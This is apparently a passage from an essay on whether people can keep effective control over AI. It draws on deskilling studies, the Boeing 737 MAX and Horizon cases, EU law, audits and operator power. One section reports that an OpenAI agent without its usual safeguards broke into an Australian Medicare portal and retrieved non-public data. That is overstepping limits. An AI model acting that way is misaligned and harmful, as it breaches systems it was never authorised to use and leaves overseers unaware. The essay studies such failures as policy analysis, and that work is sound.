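The evidence about learners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) studied 52 programmers, most with several years' experience, as they used a software library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. All participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

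The quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, read it and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to supervise AI-written code. They attribute the other group's higher scores to the errors its members ran into and had to fix on their own.

How much people learned also varied with how they used the assistant. Those who had it do everything finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored only 24%. Those who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. But each group had only a handful of people, and participants chose their own way of working, so the curious ones may have learned more however they used the assistant.

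In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer-science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group had an AI agent that edited the code directly. The other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they had summaries of the agent's changes and could review each one before accepting it.

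Balepur and colleagues also found that beginners with the agent handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but understood less of it. A manager who saw only the finished work could not have told the two groups apart. When all the students then had to extend their code without the agent, the agent group did not do much better than the comparison group, despite starting from better code. Students in the agent group who pasted in the task description or accepted changes automatically tended to understand the least. The comparison group had limited AI help rather than none, so the study can't show what students would have learned without AI.

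Learners who use AI may not remember what they handed in. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study of 55 students. Immediately after the task, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. At a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any of it, compared with 4% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the comprehension tests, because a programmer can forget the wording of a line and still know what it does.

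The largest of these experiments took place in a Turkish secondary school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand pupils practise mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that would give them answers, a tutoring version that gave hints, or no AI. During practice, the pupils who could get answers did 48% better than those without AI, and the pupils who got hints did 127% better. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with answers did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, and did not realise that they had learned less. Those who had practised with hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

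The tutoring version's hints may account for only part of the difference, because teachers had supplied that version with correct solutions and common mistakes, whereas the other version often got the problems wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion of Social Europe's writer that accuracy made no difference and that what mattered was who did the thinking.

AI does not always hold learners back. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI detection with others who had trained conventionally. The AI group later did better on measures of quality, though the study included only six doctors and did not assign them at random. Colonoscopy might plausibly differ from programming because a mark on the screen shows trainees what to look for, but they still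 hold the camera and decide what to do. An agent that writes the code leaves the student much less to do.

In a survey of programmers for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share named reduced understanding of the code. These answers reflect what respondents fear or think they have noticed, and a test might find something different. Nearly all of the 20 programmers interviewed said they tried to understand an unfamiliar task before handing it to AI.

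### Doing the work and judging it

Most of these experiments measured what people could do without AI. Only the mammography study and the Pakistani trial gave professionals incorrect AI advice and counted how often they followed it, and neither tested whether long use of AI had made them worse at resisting it. Shen and Tamkin came close by testing whether people could find errors in code, but their quiz did not involve supervising an AI system. None of the studies followed overseers for years to see whether they caught a smaller share of the system's mistakes, as the argument's third premise predicts, so support for that premise is still indirect.

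Unaided skill matters more for catching some errors than others. When a colonoscopy system fails to mark a growth, the doctor has to find it unaided, and that is the skill the Polish and Norwegian researchers measured. Dismissing a false mark is a different skill, and a doctor could be good at one and poor at the other. Similarly, the official may be able to spot an implausible figure in the vaccine plan even if she couldn't draw up a plan herself. But she needs a rough idea of what figure would be plausible, which people usually get from doing such work themselves.

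### Safer on average

An improving system can make its overseers less careful and still reduce the number of errors that reach the public. If the system errs in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, then errors get through in a share *e* × (1 − *c*) of cases.

| | System errs | Reviewers catch | Errors get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10% | 80% | 2% |
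| Improved system | 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Improved system after conditions change | 10% | 30% | 7% |

The improved system makes so few errors that the reviewers stop expecting them. In 10,000 ordinary cases, 140 errors now get through instead of 200, so the public is better off. Then conditions change, perhaps because a new disease spreads mainly among children, and the system errs as often as the original one did. The present reviewers let through 700 errors in 10,000 cases, whereas the original reviewers would have let through 200.

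An organisation that looked only at averages might never see the problem, because the improved system would let through more errors overall than the original only if the changed conditions covered more than about 11% of cases. If every error matters equally, the improved system is therefore the better choice as long as such conditions are rare. The choice is harder if errors in the unusual cases do the most damage or all occur in the same week.

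The result depends on how far the reviewers' attention falls. Wolfe's volunteers went from catching 93% of the targets to 70%, a much smaller drop than in the table. If the reviewers of the improved system still caught 70% of errors, the overall rate of uncaught errors would be only 3% after conditions changed.

The reviewers might also start paying attention again. If they still catch only 30% of errors when the system's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, they will find errors in 3% of cases instead of 0.6%. Somebody who counts these catches would see the fivefold increase and could warn them. Within days, reviewers who had only been inattentive could be catching most errors again. Reviewers who had lost the skill, or never had it, would still miss most errors, however worried they were.

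### Keeping overseers able to judge

Mitchell and colleagues collect about two dozen measures that could help, from forced breaks to software that prompts users to say what evidence would change their minds. They recommend combining several, because no single one is enough. Many come from research on older kinds of automation, and the position paper does not test them on people who oversee AI agents. The evidence for the main measures varies widely.

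**Practice without the tool.** Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and suggest rotating them between assisted and unassisted work. In 2013 American regulators similarly urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because automation had eroded their skills. But the Polish doctors already worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and performed nearly half of their later examinations unassisted. If AI caused the drop in their detection rate, regular unassisted work did not prevent it. Practice probably does more to preserve a skill than to keep people alert, and it needs feedback. The official would learn little from drawing up plans by hand if nobody could tell her whether they were good.

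**Seeded errors.** An organisation can plant known errors in a system's output and see whether the overseer catches them. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a later study (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of images with many targets, together with feedback, helped volunteers catch more of the rare targets afterwards. Planted errors also let an organisation measure the catch rate *c*, which it otherwise can't know because it never sees the errors that everyone missed.

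In a draft plan, the ministry could halve the number of beds at one hospital and see whether the official notices, as long as somebody corrects the error before the plan takes effect. This tests only for errors that somebody can think of. An overseer who learns to spot missing beds may be no better at noticing kinds of mistakes that nobody at the ministry has imagined, and with an opaque system those mistakes may be the main concern.

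Overseers who write down their own answer before seeing the system's are less likely to start from its answer and adjust too little. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published an experiment in which 199 people got advice about food from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. This group followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but still followed some of it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to avoid those designs.

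Deciding first also takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save. The official could not draft a complete plan, but she could write down which five districts she expects to receive the most vaccine, and why. If the system's plan differed from her list, she would know which districts to ask about first.

The Turkish experiment is the best evidence that designing an AI to give hints instead of answers can avoid harm to learners. But the pupils who received hints did no better in the exam than pupils without AI, so the experiment does not show that hints teach more than ordinary practice. In Balepur's experiment, students with the limited chatbot understood their code better but took longer and made more mistakes in it, and students generally preferred the agent. A firm that wants its juniors to become competent reviewers may have to accept slower work from them for a while.

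Some other proposals change the job rather than the person. Mitchell and colleagues suggest dropping output targets that discourage careful review and barring people from approving work they benefit from. Both suggestions make sense at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where an output target came with a much heavier load for reviewers. Managers could also watch for reviewers who approve complex changes as quickly as simple ones. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is surveillance of employees, and reviewers who know about it can evade it by leaving a page open without reading it.

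One objection is that people will adapt without any of this, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues rightly answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it is working. But their evidence that people are failing to adapt relies heavily on users' own accounts, and the Norwegian trial shows that professionals can use AI for months without measurable harm.

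A deeper objection is that some skills are not worth keeping. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that archers lost their work to gunpowder and copyists lost theirs to the printing press. Few people regret being slower at mental arithmetic than their grandparents. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) accepts the example of the calculator but argues that it may not apply to language models. A calculator is very reliable, replaces one narrow skill, and makes rare errors that seldom do much harm. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, which are skills they also need to tell whether a model is wrong.

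Only some of the skills that a language model replaces are worth protecting, namely those that somebody would need to notice a failure or to take over after one. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact syntax of a command will matter less as AI writes more code, and their quiz did not test it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM, considers a few abilities non-negotiable, such as verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. Those are sensible minimums for a citizen, but too general for an overseer. The vaccine ministry can safely do without staff who can add up forty rows by hand, but it still needs somebody who can say how much a shortage of hospital beds ought to change a district's share.

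## Authority without the ability to evaluate

The ministry may still employ such a person, but that does not help the official if she signs before hearing from them. She is guaranteed only *nominal control*, meaning that she has the authority to stop the system but can't tell when she should. *Effective control* is the ability to get a system to do what one intends, notice when it doesn't, and correct it.

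According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), an overseer can reduce a system's risks only if she can change the system's behavior or its consequences. She must also know enough about her situation, be able to stay attentive and carry out her decisions, and want to do the job properly. For someone in an office, this mostly means having information, competence, time and the power to intervene. The vaccine official needs the hospital records behind the plan, the training to see what they imply, and enough days to study them. Time is often the first of these to run short. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), Ben Green, who studies public-sector algorithms, says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

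Someone can be permitted to intervene without having the power to do so. Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-options* for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The official's right to refuse is close to a pseudo-option if nobody can draw up another plan.

A shortage of any one condition limits the value of the others. As an invented example, suppose the official has the necessary information for 80% of bad plans, recognises the fault in half of those, has time to act on 70% of the faults she recognises, and stops 90% of the plans she acts on. She then stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25%, of all bad plans. Giving her an absolute right to stop any plan would raise this only to 28%, while training her to recognise 80% of the faults would raise it to 40%. However, competence takes years to build, much longer than a legislature needs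 to grant a right.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another test for control, with two conditions. The system's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people in charge, and it should be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. The vaccine system might meet the first condition, since it is designed to save lives, as the ministry wishes. It fails the second if the contractor's engineers can't explain the allocation either.

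### Weber's dilettante

Rulers had this problem long before computers. The sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, published soon after his death in 1920, argued that a political master, whether a king, a parliament or the people, always faces trained officials as a "dilettante facing the expert". When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber also argued that officials protect their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and that they prefer a badly informed parliament.

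Weber described some defences that rulers had against officials who knew more than they did. Rulers gathered experts into councils and had the experts check one another. They could replace an obstructive official with one of the many juniors hoping for promotion. A constitutional king often had more influence over his administration than an absolute one, because he learned things from public criticism that his officials did not tell him.

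Weber also argued that being indispensable does not by itself give a group power, since slaves were indispensable in slave economies and had none. So a ministry that depends on a contractor has not necessarily handed over control, and the contractor may care more about winning the next contract than about influencing vaccine policy. But Weber thought private businesses knew their own fields better than any bureaucracy did, because a firm that miscalculates can go bankrupt, while an official who publishes wrong statistics suffers no direct loss. A government regulating an AI developer is therefore dealing with the kind of expert Weber considered hardest to control.

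Weber's account fits AI badly in one respect. He assumed that every official act had reasons people could debate, even if officials hid them, but an AI developer's files may contain no such reasons for the system's decisions.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the same difficulty through American government since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. Caputo calls it the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expertise to deal with new technology, but that expertise makes their work hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Justice John Paul Stevens of the Supreme Court once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts increasingly checked whether an agency had followed the right procedure, which they could judge, instead of whether its decision was right. According to Caputo, federal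 agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government is cutting its expert staff.

### Ministers and makers

When a minister who is not an expert directs epidemiologists, the people doing the work understand it. AI has made it much more common for non-experts to have a machine do work that they could neither do nor check themselves. Suppose the owner of a small clinic has an AI agent build its appointment system. The system works whenever she tries it, but she has no way of knowing that anyone who guesses a web address can read her patients' records.

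Unlike the minister, the clinic owner has no specialists who may object, no budget for second opinions and no auditor who will eventually visit. She is the authority, the overseer and the operator at once, and no professional with a reputation to lose is involved in carrying out her request. A programmer would probably have asked her who should be allowed to see the records.

One clinic can do less harm than a ministry, but there may be millions of users like its owner, and the patients never agreed to the risk. The remedies also differ, since a minister can hire people, while the clinic owner mostly needs products that are safe by default and tests that someone else has written. The physics enthusiast who published a theorem he could not verify had Lean to check it for him, but no comparable tool exists for most of what people now make with AI.

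### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

Authorities have lost effective control even over conventional software that its makers could explain. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

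The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal authority to approve the Boeing 737 MAX but lacked the staff to check everything itself, so Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf. In the original design, the plane's automated flight-control software, MCAS, could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time and acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

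A panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. By delegating work to Boeing, the agency had kept its authority to approve but lost much of the information it needed to use that authority well. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the delegates who answered reported perceiving undue pressure.

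Ignorance only partly explains the FAA's delay in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, although their regulators knew less about the software. Regulators need much less understanding to ground a plane than to certify one, as long as the failure is as visible as a crash.

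### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999, the British Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran its branches keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system operated by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed that money was missing, sub-postmasters had to repay it, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

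Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who used computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this rule because it had become burdensome, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. When the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over shortfalls in their accounts, that evidence was in error logs held by Fujitsu, which ran the accounting system. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster accused over a shortfall of about £74,000, repeatedly asked for fuller records of the system's faults and didn't get them. A court sent her to prison in 2010, when she was pregnant.

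In 2019 a High Court judge examined the system in detail. He found that its bugs could create false shortfalls, that its first version was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

The courts had all the power they needed but could not tell that the figures were wrong. The presumption also left the defendants, who had even less information, to show the error. Automation bias usually refers to a tendency in individuals, but here something close to it had become a rule of evidence. As at the FAA, though, some people in authority knew enough to act sooner. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who testified for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, and the Post Office did not tell the people it had already convicted.

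Horizon was opaque to the courts because of secrecy and a lack of expertise, but a determined judge could eventually understand it. If a neural network had produced the shortfalls, even full disclosure might not have explained them, so a presumption of reliability would have been harder to rebut and more dangerous.

### An intruder in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it turned to the Medicare website. It found a way to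 make the server run its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that takes security tips from the public |
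| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learn of it |

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It said a review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

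Australia had legal authority over the portal but took 84 days to learn that an intruder had been inside it, and learned only because OpenAI, the company responsible, disclosed it. OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any moment but apparently did not know about the intrusion for several weeks. Both were like Wiener's patient who cannot sense the position of his own body. For the four weeks after 12 August, OpenAI also decided alone when the government would learn about the break-in on the government's server.

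This case differs from the vaccine plan because Australia had neither chosen to rely on the agent nor agreed to supervise it. Ordinary bureaucracy also caused some of the delay. Staff confirmed the flaw four days after reading the email, which suggests they lacked information more than competence. A duty to report such incidents promptly to a staffed address would have helped a good deal, even if nobody at the agency understood language models.

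### Laws that require a human

European law already tries to guarantee effective control in some settings. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the article as requiring a design that lets overseers understand what the system can and can't do, guard against automation bias, interpret results properly, reject or overrule a result, and shut the system down. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

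The list comes close to the conditions for effective control, but in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that until late 2027, whether there is a real human fallback will depend mostly on contracts.

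Some of the duties will also be hard to enforce. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the design and on the setting in which people work. A provider can put a warning in the manual but can't stop a hospital from giving each doctor ninety seconds per scan, and an inspector would struggle to prove that an overseer wasn't sufficiently aware of the bias. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the usual models of oversight were designed for systems that classify something and hand the result to a person, whereas an agent may act before anyone sees a result.

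Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that regulators do not accept a token review, such as an employee clicking "approve". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also made the rule harder to avoid by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though a person at the lender formally decides.

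*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts the two provisions. The natural reading of Article 22 requires a human to take part in each decision, while Article 14 requires someone who can effectively supervise the system and intervene when necessary. The supervision Article 14 requires may protect people better. An analyst who studies ten thousand credit decisions could notice that a system rejects nearly everyone from one town, which a clerk who approves the decisions one by one would probably miss.

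### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies from around the world and argues that they can do harm. It finds that they are based on the assumption that people can supervise algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support. In an experiment that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, people recruited online read about defendants awaiting trial and predicted who would reoffend or fail to appear in court. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were. They also used the score differently for black and white defendants.

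If oversight does not work, a rule requiring it protects nobody, but it lets a government agency adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. The agency can answer every criticism of the algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the clerk who clicked "approve" rather than on the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case before the system goes into use.

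Defenders of oversight accept much of this. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux concedes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He concludes that institutions should be designed on that assumption, just as democracies design public offices to guard against abuse by their holders. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and cite cases in which people did catch a machine's errors. They also describe a promising division of labour in which the system gives a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this is more accurate than letting the person choose any answer.

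Another reply is that critics define oversight too narrowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear from developers who watch for patterns over weeks and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. Someone who compares scans with later diagnoses could find an error that a radiologist has missed fifty times. But Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

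The two sides now disagree mainly about who has to prove what. Green's position seems stronger for systems that make decisions about people's liberty or income, since an agency that claims to have effective overseers can test them by planting errors and counting how many they catch. If it refuses, the public has little reason to count the overseers as a safeguard. Abolishing the oversight requirement would be worse, because then nobody inside the agency would have even the right to stop the system.

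### Where an authority can get judgement

An authority that can't evaluate a system itself can employ people who can. The US Congress did this from 1972 to 1995 with its Office of Technology Assessment, which it funded from its own budget. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified studies, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. He concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy, a finding few contractors would have given their customer. Congress closed the office to save money. Experts who can evaluate AI are hard to hire because AI companies compete for them. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

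Britain has pooled its experts in the publicly funded AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. In a December 2025 report, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, though finding them had become much harder in some cases. Ministers could not have discovered this themselves, and companies had little reason to publicize it. But the institute cannot block a model's release or require a developer to provide access, so its access depends partly on staying on good terms with the companies it examines.

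Illinois provides for compulsory audits, which don't depend on a company's goodwill, in a measure known as SB 315. But the company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors who find too much may lose customers. Esther Duflo and colleagues showed how much this matters in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

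Regulators also have to be able to tell whether companies comply. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. Researchers who looked at 391 employers found only 18 published audits, partly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The city's enforcement agency also couldn't check compliance well. It reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible violation, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17.

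An audit is itself a credence good, since an authority that could judge its quality would hardly need it. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would address this by requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public state registry and pay a fee, and by letting people report misconduct. The registry would have no access to AI systems, but it could give buyers a record of which auditors had drawn complaints, though a lenient auditor's customers are unlikely to complain.

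The remaining option is to place evaluators inside the laboratory, which some developers have offered to do. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the advantages and limits. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training, which gave METR information that outsiders could not have learned from testing alone. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR examined. But OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, so readers had to trust that they had not removed anything important.

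Nuclear regulators have decades of experience with such an arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every power plant. They can go almost anywhere without notice, and the industry pays for them through fees to the commission, so no plant can choose or dismiss its inspector. Even so, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002 discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked on the site, but nobody had put the signs together.

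All of these arrangements also have to keep up with changes to the AI systems. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions, and that an important enough change to the model should trigger a new legal process. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. The vaccine ministry would need a new audit whenever the contractor made a major change to the planner. However, the contractor would usually know about a change first, and might be the only one able to tell whether it was major.

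## Control by a small group of skilled operators

If only the contractor can tell what a change to the planner does, its engineers can alter the plan in ways the ministry never agreed to. Suppose one of them adjusts how much weight the system gives to travel time, and her home district gets 4,000 extra vaccine doses. The plan is still consistent and comes with a sensible explanation, so the official signs it, and nobody at the ministry knows that an engineer has changed vaccine policy.

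The argument that power will pass to such people has four steps:

1. Running the strongest AI systems takes access or skill that few people have.
2. The people they answer to cannot check what they do.
3. Their discretion therefore grows.
4. Some of them may use it for themselves.

This is a milder version of the second outcome in the passage that Joy reprinted, in which a tiny elite controls the large systems.

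Rare skill does not by itself give anyone much power. Few people can perform heart surgery, but surgeons don't run the health service, partly because hospitals can count how many patients survive and other surgeons can review an operation. The argument therefore depends heavily on its second step. If nobody can check an engineer's choices, her superiors can still tell her what they want, but she decides what that means in practice. Much of this is innocent, since somebody has to decide whether the planner should count a case that a hospital reported three weeks late, and the ministry may be glad to leave that to her. Over the years she might settle hundreds of such questions, and each decision changes where some vaccine goes.

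In a large enough group of operators, somebody will probably be willing to cheat, even if operators are no worse than other people. How much harm that person can do depends on whether colleagues would have to help, and whether they would notice.

### What is scarce

When Weizenbaum wrote in 1976, anyone who wanted a computer to do something new usually needed a programmer. Today's systems take instructions in plain language, so a self-described non-mathematician can use one to produce a theorem, and a clinic owner can use one to build an appointment system. Lack of operating skill therefore excludes far fewer people than it used to, and it helps to consider it separately from other shortages.

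| Scarce thing | What it allows | How others could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Building a leading model, changing its behaviour, judging its work | Hire specialists or train them for years |
| Computing power | Running many copies of a model for a long time | Buy or rent it, at great expense |
| Permission | Using an unreleased model, or one without its usual safeguards | Persuade or legally compel the developer |
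| Inside knowledge | Knowing what a model was trained on, what it can do and who uses it | Rely on disclosure, inspectors or whistleblowers |

People who have the right model still need computing power. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for its proof about fluid flow. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years. A university department that could afford to run ten agents would need about ten years to do the same work. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that only organisations that can spend this much could reproduce such results, although anyone willing to run the Lean code can check them.

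Governments may also be short of computing power. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, compared published figures in issue 435 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Facebook had described software for training a model on more than 100,000 specialised chips at once, while the largest training run he could attribute to the US government had used a few thousand. A government can buy more chips, but until it does, it has to ask a company for computing power on that scale.

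Even an expert in the relevant mathematics may be unable to find out what a company used to train its model. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a related fluid problem with Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. After OpenAI told Buckmaster about its own result, he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* reports that he was told the model did not look up user data, but got no answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster said he was not accusing anyone, and OpenAI has denied using the pair's unpublished work. He could not check this himself and had to rely on the company's word.

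People who only want to use AI are now limited mainly by permission and computing power, while people who want to oversee it are limited mainly by a lack of inside knowledge. Few people have the talent to build and modify the strongest models, but even their employers can quickly cancel their access. The phrase "skilled operators" is somewhat misleading, because much of the power belongs to executives who decide who may use which systems, and some of these executives could not operate the systems without help.

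### Models that few people may use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that could let an attacker crash machines remotely.

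In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

The safety case for these restrictions is strong. A model can find a flaw in an afternoon, but the software's maker has to write a fix, test it and install it on millions of machines, some of them in hospitals that can't easily shut them down. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The Medicare breach showed that this danger is real.

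But restricting access to the model also means a company decides who gets protected first. A small firm that makes hospital software may need the model as much as Microsoft does, but is less likely to get it. The organisations with access can look for flaws in other people's software as well as their own. Voters in the countries that depend on this software had no say in the choice, and their governments may have had little.

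James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, distrusts this justification for restricting access. He argues that companies present themselves as indispensable guardians by warning of catastrophe while racing to build the systems they warn about. In his account, that role requires huge investment, little regulation and decision-making authority concentrated in their hands. He is right that the warnings are convenient for the companies, but they may also be true. If an outside body tests the model and confirms that it can break into well-defended networks, the case for restriction no longer depends on the company's word. It would still be unclear why the company should choose who gets access.

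The public may also be slow to learn that a stronger model exists. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September. On 8 September OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits to an internal system. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company describing that system as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and reports that the effort began on 1 September, so OpenAI was already using the stronger model before the first customers had Astra.

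Some delay between building a model and releasing it is unavoidable because the developer has to test it first, and a longer delay may mean more careful testing. But during that time the developer's staff can use a system whose abilities outsiders can't measure, so a regulator who studies only released models misses the most capable ones.

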